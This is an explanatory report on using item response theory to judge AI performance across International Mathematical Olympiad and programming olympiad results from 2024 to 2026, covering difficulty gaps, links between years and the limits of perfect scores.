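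Treating the seven marks for a problem as seven separate successes is much riskier. *IRT modeling*, a University of Tartu exercise, does this as a first approximation for six AI models that each attempted the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. If each mark were an independent fair coin toss, only 1.6% of solutions would get 0 or 7. Treating the marks as independent also counts each problem as seven pieces of evidence. If solutions actually get either 0 or 7, this makes the standard error of an ability estimate too small by a factor of about 2.6.

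### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed results most probable. Suppose the difficulties are known. The likelihood of an ability is the product of P for every problem the test taker solved and 1 − P for every problem they missed. In the Rasch model, the likelihood is highest where

P₁ + P₂ + … + P₆ = number of problems solved

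In the simplest form of IRT, the best estimate of a test taker's ability is the ability at which the expected score equals the actual score. This estimate depends on how many problems the test taker solved and how hard the whole paper was, but not on which problems they solved, so solving the hardest problem earns no extra credit. The two-parameter model does give solved problems different weights, but it weights them by discrimination rather than difficulty.

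Within one exam paper, IRT often changes the ranking little. Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM, is scored with a three-parameter IRT model. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) compares these scores with the plain share of correct answers and finds a rank correlation of 0.93. IRT is more useful when test takers have attempted different items.

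Difficulties are usually not known in advance. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that abilities are straightforward to estimate when the item parameters are known, and vice versa, but that estimation is harder in the common case where both are unknown. Forišek's program, described in *Using Item Response Theory to Rate (not only) Programmers* (2009), estimated every contestant's ability from provisional task parameters, re-estimated the task parameters from those abilities, and repeated both steps until the estimates settled.

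An IMO has over 600 contestants, which is enough to estimate the difficulty of a medium problem well. If half of 630 contestants solve it, the standard error of its difficulty is roughly 0.1. But only six contestants fully solved Problem 6 in 2025, and the same calculation gives a standard error above 0.4. Even with more contestants, an estimate of one AI system's ability would still be imprecise, because the system answers only six problems.

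### Why two years do not connect

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If every ability and every difficulty rose by 5, no predicted result would change, so the data cannot determine where zero is. Analysts choose it, often by setting the average contestant's ability or the average item's difficulty to zero. Within one year, this choice does not affect how contestants or items compare with each other.

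The choice of zero point matters a great deal when comparing years. If no test taker and no item appears in both contests, an analyst can add 5 to every ability and difficulty in the second year alone, and the model will fit both years exactly as well as before. No amount of data from the two contests can determine the offset between their scales. In the two-parameter model, the size of the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations leaves the fit unchanged. Linking two years under that model therefore requires two constants, one for the zero point and one for the unit.

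Suppose an AI system has an ability of 1.0 one year and 1.8 the next, where zero is the average contestant's ability in that year. If the two groups of students were equally strong, the system improved by 0.8. If the second group was 0.3 stronger, it improved by 1.1, and if the second group was 0.8 weaker, it did not improve at all. Comparisons based on medals or the equipercentile conversion assume that the groups are equally strong, and so do comparisons based on IRT when there is no anchor.

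Someone who took both papers, and whose ability had not changed in between, would let us estimate the missing constant, but only imprecisely. For the two papers in the next example, the standard error of the link would be 1.64 units with one such solver and 0.16 with a hundred. However, students who return to the IMO have usually improved, which biases the estimate, and averaging over more of them does not remove the bias.

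### The same solver on two papers

The example uses the Rasch model, a solver of ability 1, and two papers on which each problem is scored either 7 or 0. One paper has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The other has five fairly easy problems and one extremely hard one.

| | Balanced paper | Lopsided paper |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulties | −2, −2, 0, 0, 2, 2 | −2, −1, −1, −0.5, 0, 4 |
| Average difficulty | 0 | −0.08 |
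| Chances of success | 95%, 95%, 73%, 73%, 27%, 27% | 95%, 88%, 88%, 82%, 73%, 5% |
| Expected number solved | 3.91 | 4.31 |
| Expected score | 27.3 | 30.2 |
| Standard error of ability | 1.07 | 1.24 |

The two papers have almost the same average difficulty, but the same solver can expect nearly three more points on the lopsided one. Someone who assumed the second paper was like the first would conclude that the solver's ability had risen from 1.0 to about 1.5.

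The standard error comes from a quantity called information. As Forišek explains, an item contributes a²P(1 − P), which is just P(1 − P) in the Rasch model. The standard error is

SE = 1 / √(sum of the items' information)

An item is most informative when P is one half, where it contributes 0.25. At P = 95% or 5% it contributes only 0.045, because the result is nearly certain beforehand. The six contributions add up to 0.877 for the balanced paper and 0.646 for the lopsided one, and these sums give the two standard errors.

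The solver's raw score varies less from one attempt to another on the lopsided paper than on the balanced one, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points compared with 6.6. This doesn't make the lopsided paper a more precise measure of ability, because its scores also change less with ability. Going from ability 1 to ability 2 adds 3.5 expected points on the lopsided paper and 5.7 on the balanced one.

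Neither measurement is precise. The usual 95% interval is about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so on the balanced paper it runs from roughly −1.1 to 3.1. Solvers at the two ends of that range would average 14 and 38 points. Even an ideal paper, with all six problems exactly at the solver's level, would have a standard error of 0.82. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take about 76 problems like those on the balanced paper, or nearly 13 olympiads.

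These figures depend on the assumed discrimination. If every problem on the balanced paper had a discrimination of 2, the standard error would fall from 1.07 to 0.77. Real olympiad problems may discriminate better or worse than the example assumes, so the margin of error on an AI result should be based on discrimination estimated from students' marks.

### Five solved and one missed

The 2025 IMO paper was much like the lopsided one, and both AI systems solved every problem on it except Problem 6. The next table gives the chance of the same pattern on the lopsided paper.

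| Ability | Chance of solving the five easier problems and missing the hardest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 5 | 26% |

A solver of ability 1 and a solver of ability 4 are about equally likely to produce this result, even though the stronger solver's odds of solving any given problem are 20 times higher. The five successes make a low ability unlikely and the one failure makes a very high ability somewhat unlikely, but no problem on the paper distinguishes between the abilities in the middle.

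The maximum likelihood estimate is 2.5, with a standard error of 1.7. Solving five problems on the balanced paper would give almost the same estimate, 2.4, but a smaller standard error, 1.2, because two of its problems have a difficulty of 2. The very hard problem adds little information. *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024) makes the same point about classroom exams, where even the best students are likely to fail an overly difficult item.

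Burnham wished for a somewhat easier version of Problem 6, which in IRT terms means an item that provides more information at the ability level he cared about. The calculation supports his complaint that the paper could not distinguish modest progress from large progress, but it does not show that progress was modest.

### A test as a distribution of difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general theory in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026). They place each item in a benchmark on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. A model's score is its average success rate at those points on the scale. A comparison of two models therefore depends partly on how difficult the items are, because one model may do better on hard items but not on easy ones.

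To measure how far a test departs from the mix of difficulties that its users care about, they use the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the average distance that the items would have to move along the scale to match the desired mix. If D is the gap between two models' scores, their first theorem says

|D on the test − D on the desired mix| ≤ L × W

Here L limits how fast one model's lead can change as items get harder. If the lead changes by at most one percentage point for each hundredth of the scale, L is 1. A W of 0.085 can then change the lead by at most 8.5 percentage points, so a model that leads by more than that stays ahead. Sun and colleagues suggest an even spread of difficulties as a neutral default when users have no particular mix in mind.

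The bound covers only the choice of items. Luck in the answers adds a second term, √(2 log(2/δ)/(nk)), where n is the number of items, k is the number of attempts at each, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 30 items, 32 attempts and δ = 5%, the term is 0.088. With six items and one attempt, it is 1.11, which is more than the largest possible lead of 1, so the theorem cannot guarantee the ranking of two systems from one olympiad.

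The paper's second main result concerns gaps between neighbouring difficulties. Suppose a model improves only on items within some stretch of the difficulty scale. If that stretch is no wider than the largest gap, it may contain no items, in which case the improvement is undetectable however many times the model takes the test. If the stretch is wider than the largest gap, enough repeated attempts will reveal the improvement. Running a system a thousand times on the 2025 IMO would therefore give an accurate success rate on those six problems but no information about the empty region below Problem 6.

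Such a narrow improvement is impossible in the Rasch model, where greater ability raises the chance of success on every item. The theorem is about the worst case, and real progress usually also improves results on easier and harder problems. The example of ability 1 and ability 4 shows that a wide gap still causes problems when improvement is broad.

Sun and colleagues then examined 25 benchmarks. For most of these, they ran 12 language models of very different strengths and fitted a one-parameter model like Rasch's, adding a guessing parameter for multiple-choice tests. The table gives six of the results, including three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a short-answer contest for school students.

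| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 675 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.142 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |

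On each AIME, five gaps with no items cover about half of the difficulty range. More items help but do not guarantee small gaps. HumanEval has over five times as many items as the 2026 AIME, but its largest gap is wider. ScienceQA has small gaps, but its item difficulties are spread very unevenly. Of the 25 benchmarks, ten were at least 0.10 from an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10.

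By the same measures, the lopsided paper has a distance of 0.21 and a largest gap of 0.67, both worse than any of the 25. The balanced paper is only a little better, at 0.14 and 0.50. Six problems cannot cover a wide range of difficulty without large gaps, whatever difficulties the jury chooses.

Sun and colleagues rescaled each benchmark so that its easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1, which puts the figures for different benchmarks in different units. In the example, the lopsided paper's largest gap is twice as wide as the balanced paper's in units of ability, but only a third wider after rescaling. Rescaling also removes any overall difference in difficulty between the three AIME papers, so the table can show that each paper has gaps but not whether 2026 was harder than 2024.

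The largest gaps are also somewhat uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.017 to 0.041. That is enough to cast doubt on the order of the 2024 and 2025 papers, though not on the existence of large gaps.

One remedy is to write questions at the difficulty levels a test lacks. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions, estimated the difficulty of each new version by giving it to the original 12 models, and asked human experts to check the final choices. On the AIME papers, adding three questions reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps in difficulty by 33% to 38%. An olympiad jury could not use this method before a contest, but researchers testing an AI system can add their own problems.

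### Evidence from programming contests

Informatics olympiads suit IRT better than the IMO does, because a computer runs each program on many separate test cases. In *Objective Scoring for Computing Competition Tasks* (2006), Kemkes, Vasiga and Cormack used IRT to study how well scores from these cases reflect contestants' achievement, and whether programs that fail some of them should earn partial credit. Forišek reports that they applied it to the 2005 International Olympiad in Informatics, looked at the balance of easy and hard cases, and proposed scoring methods that separated contestants better.

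Cormack's *Random Factors in IOI 2005 Test Case Scoring* (2006) gives detailed figures for the same contest, but uses classical test theory, which assumes that every contestant's score has the same margin of error. The 295 contestants faced six tasks with 20 or 24 test cases each. Cormack repeatedly drew new sets of cases at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rankings each time.

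The choice of test cases alone made many medals uncertain. The 95% interval around a contestant's rank included a medal boundary for 35% of gold medallists, 65% of silver medallists and 60% of bronze medallists. The choice of tasks would have added uncertainty that Cormack did not measure.

He also varied the mix of easy and hard cases. When he made a third or two-thirds of the cases easy, instead of half, contestants moved less than they did by chance. Removing all the hard cases had a much larger effect, with an error of 0.29 standard deviations compared with 0.11 from chance, and most of the error was among the top contestants. Removing all the easy cases had the same effect among the bottom contestants. This fits the theory of gaps well, since the proportions mattered little as long as some cases tested each level.

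More test cases did not always provide more information, either. On the hard cases of one task, 224 contestants scored zero, 50 got everything right, and only 21 scored in between. Cases that the same people pass and fail are almost a single item. Cormack recommended adding a new class of truly easy cases instead of more of the existing kinds.

Forišek used IRT to rate contestants and predict results. His first data set had 88 tasks from two years of Slovak national contests and over 300 contestants. Tasks earned 0 to 10 points, so he split each into three yes-or-no items for whether the contestant scored at least 3, 6, and 9 points. To check the fit, he grouped contestants by estimated ability and compared each group's predicted and actual scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for 64 of the tasks. The worst misfits were three hard tasks that only ten people had attempted.

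That check used the same results that had produced the estimates, so a good fit was expected. As a stricter test, Forišek fitted the model to 560 tasks and over 12,000 contestants from TopCoder, a programming contest site, and predicted who would advance from the first two online rounds of its 2008 tournament. He scored the predictions by their log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero is better.

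| Round | IRT model | TopCoder's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First | −812.26 | −818.85 |
| Second | −394.68 | −372.04 |

IRT predicted the first round slightly better than TopCoder's ratings did and the second round worse by a larger margin, so it was competitive but no better overall. Unlike the ratings, however, it could predict how many contestants would get the positive score they needed to advance. For the first round it predicted 873, fewer than the 900 available places, and 864 advanced.

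To examine whether contests had become harder, Forišek then combined an IRT analysis of past results with a study of the topics and efficiency that tasks required (*The Difficulty of Programming Contests Increases*, 2010). He concluded that contestants were getting better and tasks were getting harder. Raw scores could have stayed level throughout, since the two trends have opposite effects on them.

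Separating the trends requires a link between years, and returning contestants are the obvious one. His 2009 model held each contestant's ability constant over time. If returning contestants had improved by half a unit, the model would have made the new tasks look half a unit easier than they were. This flaw would have led him to understate the rise in difficulty, so it could not have produced his result on its own.

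### Where the assumptions fail

Every model so far describes ability with one number, but a system might have an ability of 3 in most of mathematics and −1 in combinatorics. If every problem has a difficulty of 1, its expected score is 26.3 points on a paper with two combinatorics problems and 31.7 on a paper with one. Under a one-number model, the system would appear to have improved by 0.6 units from the first paper to the second, even though it hadn't changed. Google's 2024 systems, which solved everything except the combinatorics problems, may have had a profile like this.

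Multidimensional IRT estimates a separate ability for each area, but one olympiad has only one or two problems in most areas. Even on larger tests, Sun and colleagues could not get stable results from most of their two- and three-dimensional models. They reasonably chose the one-dimensional model, but their failure to fit the more complicated models is not evidence that the simple one is true. Some items may also be harder for AI than for people of equal overall ability, and no single scale can fix that.

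The assumption of equal discrimination also looks weakest for contests. Sun and colleagues compared the one- and two-parameter models using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. By this criterion, the one-parameter model was better for 21 of the 25 benchmarks. The four exceptions were all mathematics tests, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Sun and colleagues kept the one-parameter model for those four too, because the two-parameter fits had numerical problems.

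IRT also multiplies the probabilities of results on separate problems, which is valid only if those results are independent given ability. Olympiad problems violate this assumption because they share a time limit. A model fitted to the 2017 marks would count the time students lost on Problem 2 as extra difficulty in Problem 3, and would overrate an AI system that solved Problem 3 without that time pressure. Forišek's three items per task also violate the assumption, because anyone who reaches 9 points has already reached 3 and 6.

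Testers usually deal with dependent items by combining them into one larger item with partial credit. For Forišek's tasks, that would mean one item scored from 0 to 10. For the IMO, it would mean one item per day, scored from 0 to 21, which would overstate the evidence less but leave only two items. Giving contestants one problem at a time would prevent the timing problem, but it would make the competition very different.

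The assumption of constant ability is reasonable for a fixed AI model during one contest. Between contests, analysts can treat each new version of a system as a new test taker. For people who improve gradually, a common remedy is to update ratings after each result, as in the Elo system from chess, which Pelanek (2016), in *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems*, applies to students and exercises:

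new ability = old ability + K × (result − P)

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K = 0.4, a student of ability 1 who solves an item of difficulty 2 gains 0.29, and the item's difficulty falls by the same amount. The programming site Codeforces also rates problems and contestants on one scale. According to *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems*, contestants should solve a problem with their own rating in half of their contests.

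Updating the ratings allows for changes in ability, but it does not show what caused a surprising result. If everyone improves at once, the formula raises the students' ratings and lowers the items' ratings, with K determining the split. The scale keeps its meaning only if some items or test takers stay the same.

### Perfect scores

A contestant with a perfect score has no finite maximum likelihood estimate of ability. The expected number of solved problems approaches six as ability rises but never reaches it, so the likelihood keeps increasing. For a contestant who solves nothing, the likelihood keeps increasing as ability falls. A problem that everybody or nobody solves likewise has no finite estimate of difficulty. In IRT, the ceiling that RedNote and Huawei reached in 2026 appears as the lack of a finite ability estimate.

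Forišek gives an example in which the trouble affects every contestant. Seven contestants solve 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6 problems, and each solves all the problems that the one below solved plus one more. Their order is clear, but the likelihood is highest when some of the contestants have an ability of minus infinity and the rest have an ability of plus infinity, which loses most of that order. He therefore limited abilities and difficulties to the range from −10 to 10, and with those limits the seven contestants come out evenly spaced.

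Another common remedy is a prior, an assumption, made before seeing any results, about how ability is distributed. Sun and colleagues used a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With that prior, the most probable ability for a perfect scorer on the balanced paper is 1.6. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 3.6. The data are the same, so the two-unit difference comes entirely from the choice of prior.

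Setting a lower limit on a perfect scorer's ability requires no prior. On the balanced paper, a solver of ability 1.2 has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, and weaker solvers have a smaller chance. A perfect scorer's ability is therefore probably above 1.2, but measuring how far above would require harder problems.

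## The view that progress outruns differences in difficulty

The best AI result at the IMO rose from a silver medal in 2024 to a perfect score in 2026. Some people who follow these results think that corrections for difficulty hardly matter when progress is this fast. A correction usually moves a score by a few points, and they doubt that this could account for the improvement.

### The argument from pace

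The news agency AFP took this view of the 2026 contest in a report published by Estado de Minas as *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026). It called AI's progress rapid and noted that two years earlier Google had reached only silver level and had needed two or three days to solve four problems. Willison likewise found Google's 2025 gold "much more impressive" than its 2024 silver because the system no longer needed extra time or a human translator. No correction based on students' marks can account for such improvements.

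OpenAI's account of its 2025 result relies on a longer trend. Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, called gold at the IMO "a longstanding grand challenge in AI" in an announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. He argued that IMO problems demand more sustained creative thinking than earlier tests. He estimated that the best people need about six seconds for one of the school arithmetic problems that once challenged language models, one minute for a problem from a harder set called MATH, ten minutes for an AIME problem and 100 minutes for an IMO problem.

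On Wei's scale, each new test is about ten times as demanding as the last, so an easy year at the IMO makes little difference. Even the misjudged Problem 3 of 2025 took Evan Chen about an hour to write up, much closer to Wei's figure for the IMO than for the AIME.

A second argument is that someone who discounts every result can deny any milestone. Burnham's account of 2025 for Epoch AI shows how this could happen. No model did well at first on the USA Mathematical Olympiad held that March, but Burnham thought models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed. In May, Google's Deep Think solved one of the contest's harder problems. Burnham described Deep Think's results on that contest and on the IMO as "simply realizing this latent potential".

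He may well have been right at each step. But someone who compares each result only with what they expected after the previous one can see a small advance every time, and those advances add up. Sixteen months after that American contest, AI systems had achieved full marks at the IMO.

The case for this view is strongest when 2024 is compared with 2026, leaving out 2025. The cut-offs for gold (29) and bronze (16) were the same in both years, and the silver cut-off differed by one point. If the students were about equally strong in both years, the exams were about equally hard for them.

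The equipercentile conversion gives the same answer. In 2024, 10.9% of students ranked ahead of Google's AI, which scored 28 points, counting half of those who tied with it. The same share of the 2026 field is about 73 students. That year, 55 students scored 29 or more. The IMO ranks a US student with 26 points 90th, so 89 students scored more than 26. The 73rd student therefore scored 27 or 28, which is the 2026 equivalent of Google's 28. AI gained 14 points between 2024 and 2026 in raw scores, and 14 or 15 after the correction.

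### The perfect scores of 2026

RedNote, with its model dots-note-3.0, and Huawei, with its system Celia, were the first companies to announce full marks. Both went through the IMO's official process. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, RedNote said that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under official judging. Its model was still in beta. Richard Chen reports that it was the lightest of the three models in its family, so RedNote had not entered its largest one.

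In 2026, seven of the 666 students matched the best AI score of 42. In 2025, when Google's and OpenAI's systems scored 35, five students had full marks. If ties are split evenly, the best AI result was at about the 89th percentile of contestants in 2024, the 92nd in 2025 and the 99.5th in 2026.

The official process matters because marking was contentious the year before. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the 2025 closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to judge their systems' proofs outside the normal marking procedure. Such problems have much less effect on a perfect score than on a score at a medal cut-off. Markers would have had to take more than 13 points off RedNote's or Huawei's solutions to lower the medal from gold to silver.

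Other people tested AI systems on the 2026 problems outside the official process. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the makers of the programming tool Cline, describes one such test and mentions that perfect runs by frontier models had already received extensive coverage. Cline's makers ran eight models on the six problems, and the graders did not know which model had written which proof. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 30 points, one above the gold cut-off. Its run cost 12 cents, compared with roughly $17 for Claude Fable 5.

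Results from cheap models may be better evidence of the pace of progress than the perfect scores. *MathArena* (2025) found that the models it tested scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO, which is less than 17 points, and bronze required 19. The 2026 exam was harder for strong students, yet a run costing 12 cents scored 30 points, enough for gold. The comparison is imperfect because the graders were different and the 2026 score comes from a single run by a company with a product to promote. A stricter grader could have reduced the gold to silver by deducting two points, but the graders would have had to be wrong by about two problems for the model to have done no better than those tested in 2025.

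### A solver that never improves

The argument from pace assumes that differences in difficulty between papers are small compared with progress. We can estimate those differences by imagining a solver that never improves and takes every paper. The calculation below, which is original to this report, combines the IMO's medal cut-offs with Evan Chen's difficulty ratings for 2000 to 2024 and the 2025 ratings that Burnham quoted.

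The solver always gets full marks on problems rated 25 or below and nothing on harder ones. The table shows its score and medal at each of the 26 contests.

| Problems solved | Score | Gold | Silver | Bronze | No medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | – | – | – | 2006, 2017 |
| 3 | 21 | – | 2003, 2010, 2015, 2021 | 2011, 2014, 2018, 2023, 2024 | – |
| 4 | 28 | 2012 | 2000, 2002, 2004, 2005, 2007, 2008, 2009, 2013, 2016, 2019, 2020 | 2022 | – |
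| 5 | 35 | 2025 | – | – | – |
| 6 | 42 | 2001 | – | – | – |

This solver would have won bronze in 2024 with 21 points and gold in 2025 with 35. Its makers could have announced a rise of two medal classes in a year without changing the solver. It would have made the same jump between 2011 and 2012.

Such changes are common. From one year to the next, the solver's score rises nine times, falls eight times and stays the same eight times. Six of the changes are 14 points, the value of two problems. The typical change (the square root of the average squared change) is about eight points, slightly more than the seven points that separated the leading AI results of 2024 and 2025.

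Medals only partly correct for differences in difficulty. The solver wins silver in 15 of the 26 years, but its medal changes 14 times from one year to the next. The medal cut-offs depend on how well students did on the whole paper, while the solver's score depends only on how many problems are within its limit.

The next table repeats the calculation for solvers with higher limits.

| Hardest rating the solver can manage | Gold | Silver | Bronze | No medal | Years with a perfect score | Average score |
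|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 25.3 |
| 35 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 32.8 |
| 40 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 37.4 |

The solver with a difficulty limit of 35 scores 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, the same scores that made AI headlines in those years. The two scores alone are therefore no evidence that AI improved. AI may still have improved, because Google's 2024 systems did not behave like this solver. They solved a problem rated 40 and missed one rated 35, and they needed days where the 2025 systems needed hours.

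The table also gives some support to the argument from pace. Raising the limit from 25 to 40 turns a solver that rarely wins gold into one that nearly always does. The difference is obvious over 26 papers, but it can disappear on a single paper. In 2025, for example, the solvers with limits of 25 and 40 both score 35.

A fixed limit is a simplification, because a real system's chance of solving a problem falls gradually as difficulty rises. Epoch AI finds that publicly available models solve over 95% of problems rated up to 5 on its own difficulty scale, which runs higher than 7 for the hardest olympiad problems. GPT-5 solves more than 67% of those rated 6 or 7, and Epoch AI attributes the remaining gap to reliability. If a problem moved from just above a real system's limit to just below it, the system's expected score would change less than the imaginary solver's, but luck would add some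 variation.

The results also depend on Chen's judgement. If he had rated Problem 3 of 2025 at 30 instead of 25, the solver with a limit of 25 would have scored 28 that year, exactly enough for silver. The students' marks suggest that the problem was unusually easy for its position, so a higher rating seems unlikely, but a five-point disagreement about a problem near the limit can change the solver's score by seven points.

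### Programming contests

A single series of papers could mislead by chance, so it helps to check other contests. The two leading programming contests are the IOI, for school students, and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams. At the 2025 World Finals, teams of three had five hours to solve 12 problems, with no partial credit, and the top four teams won gold.

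| Contest | AI result | Human results |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI: 49th percentile | Gold cut-off 359.71, top score 600 |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI: 98th percentile, behind five of 330 contestants | Gold cut-off 438.30 |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA: 535.4 points | Gold cut-off 361.12, top score 498.27 |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems; Google: 10 | Best team 11, fourth-placed team 9 |

The OpenAI figures for the IOI come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. In 2025 OpenAI entered the contest's online track and kept to the students' five-hour limit and cap of 50 submissions per problem. It had built a heavily fine-tuned system for the 2024 contest, but in 2025 it used general-purpose models with a light program to choose between their answers. According to The Decoder, the core model was the one that had reached gold level at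 the IMO.

The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* gives the 2025 ICPC figures. OpenAI's first answer was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and it solved the hardest on its ninth submission, according to a statement quoted by Willison. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI also beat every human at AtCoder, a Japanese contest series, the following year.

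The NVIDIA result comes from Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues' *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). They trained a large model on thousands of old contest problems and ran it during the 2026 IOI, before the tasks became public. For each task, their program wrote hundreds of candidate solutions, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to guide the next round. After five rounds it had used all 50 submissions. It scored 37 points more than the winner, Xu Qiwen (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026).

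The run was unofficial, and nobody from the IOI supervised it. Because it used up to 760 high-end graphics processors, Ficek and colleagues describe it as a comparison under equal time and submission limits but with unequal resources.

In both mathematics and programming, AI went from no gold medal in 2024 to the level of the best students or beyond in 2026, but the timing differed. Between 2024 and 2025, the best AI results rose by about three percentile points at the IMO, while OpenAI's rose by 49 at the IOI. The timing differed partly because the 2024 results came from different companies with very different systems, and the NVIDIA system of 2026 was different again. The table therefore follows the best publicised result in each contest rather than one system as it improves. Companies are also more likely to publicise good results than bad ones.

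Some comparisons avoid the problem of difficulty changing from year to year. Ficek and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model later passed the gold cut-off on the same 2024 IOI tasks that the company's earlier system had attempted. The tasks cannot have become easier, although they were public by then and might have been in o3's training data. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a model similar to the one it entered at the 2025 World Finals also reached gold level on the 2023 and 2024 problems. This was an internal test on old problems, but it makes it unlikely that Google's model reached gold level in 2025 because that year's problems were unusually easy.

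The NVIDIA experiments also show how much a comparison with students can exaggerate progress. The standard version of the search method averaged 502.0 points on the 2025 IOI and 521.7 on the 2026 IOI. The gold cut-off fell by 77 points between those contests, so the system's margin over the cut-off grew from 64 points to 161. The two tests may have used slightly different versions of the model, but its raw scores rose by only 20 points, so most of the increase in the margin came from the students finding the 2026 tasks harder.

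How a system is run can affect its score more than the year does. With one attempt at each task, NVIDIA's standard model scored 304 points on the 2025 tasks, enough for bronze. The same model scored 502 points on the same tasks when it had many more attempts and feedback from the judge. The difference of 198 points is nearly twice the rise in the gold cut-off between 2023 and 2025. A company that spends more on computing each year can therefore score higher without a better model, and correcting for difficulty would not remove that effect.

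### One year and many

The argument from pace works over long periods because progress accumulates and differences in difficulty do not. If juries keep aiming at the same level, papers set ten years apart differ in difficulty no more, on average, than papers set one year apart. Suppose a system gains seven points a year on papers of average difficulty, and an unchanged solver's score typically moves by eight points between papers. After one year, the system's gain is smaller than that typical movement. After three years, the gain is 21 points, and an easier paper is unlikely to explain it.

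A two-year gap is a borderline case. In three of the 24 pairs of contests two years apart between 2000 and 2025, the solver with a limit of 25 gains 14 points without improving, so a rise from 28 to 42 would not be conclusive on its own. The rise between 2024 and 2026 is convincing because students found those two papers about equally hard, but using that fact is itself a correction for difficulty.

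Using several contests in the same year also helps. If their difficulties vary independently, the average difficulty of four contests varies half as much as the difficulty of one. OpenAI's 2025 golds at the IMO and the IOI are useful here because they came from the same core model. An easy IMO paper might explain the IMO gold but not the IOI gold.

The argument fails for a change over a single year, such as the one from 2024 to 2025. It also fails for a result close to a cut-off, however fast AI is improving. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a small open model scored 439.28 points on the 2025 IOI when allowed up to 2,000 generated solutions, and 507.66 when allowed 5,000. Both scores count as gold, but the first was only 0.98 points out of 600 above the cut-off.

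The same caution applies to claims about beating the best human. Five runs of NVIDIA's standard method on the 2026 tasks scored between 495.0 and 545.8. All five scores were far above the gold cutoff, but the lowest was below Xu's.

A perfect score sets only a lower limit on a system's ability. A solver that can handle problems rated up to 40 would get full marks in half of the 26 years. The leading systems of 2025 solved every problem rated up to 25 and failed on one rated 50. No problem that year was rated in between, so their limit could already have been 40. If the hardest problem of 2026 were rated 40, a system with that limit would have scored 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026 without improving. The improvement in cheap public models makes it very unlikely that the field as a whole made no progress, but the perfect scores don't show how much the leading systems improved.

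Problem 6 of 2025 would be a more demanding test. It is unclear whether a later system has solved it, or when. LLM Stats' *IMO 2025* lists 35 points for M3, a later model from the Chinese company MiniMax, which is the score for solving only the other five problems. A success now would also be weaker evidence than one in July 2025, because solutions have been public since then.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has warned that the IMO may no longer separate the best ones and recommends the IOI instead, where NVIDIA's score of 535.4 was still about 65 points below the maximum. Harder mathematics tests also leave more room for improvement. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best AI model solved six of ten previously unseen problems in a test called First Proof in June 2026, a month before the perfect IMO scores. A system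 that solved seven or eight would have stood out, but at the IMO it might have tied with others at 42 points.

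## Whether problems hard for people are hard for AI

Medal cut-offs, students' average marks and expert ratings all measure how hard a problem is for people. Anyone who uses them to interpret an AI result assumes that the same problems are hard for AI. If that assumption is wrong, adjusting for difficulty using students' results can make a comparison between years less accurate. The physics and informatics olympiads give reason to doubt the assumption, because the models' scores changed by very different amounts from the gold cut-offs.

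### When a correction adds error

Suppose that one paper is harder than another by h points for students and by a points for an AI system. If nobody corrects for difficulty, the comparison between the AI's two scores is wrong by a. A correction based on students leaves an error of a − h. If h and a both have an average of zero and the same typical size, σ, and the correlation between them is ρ, then

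typical error after a full correction = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

Subtracting all of h leaves an error smaller than σ only when ρ is above one half. A more cautious analyst could subtract only ρh, which leaves an error of σ√(1 − ρ²) and never adds error on average, but this requires knowing ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | Error with no correction | Error with full correction | Error with partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
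| 0 | 1.00σ | 1.41σ | 1.00σ |
| 0.3 | 1.00σ | 1.18σ | 0.95σ |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 0.87σ |
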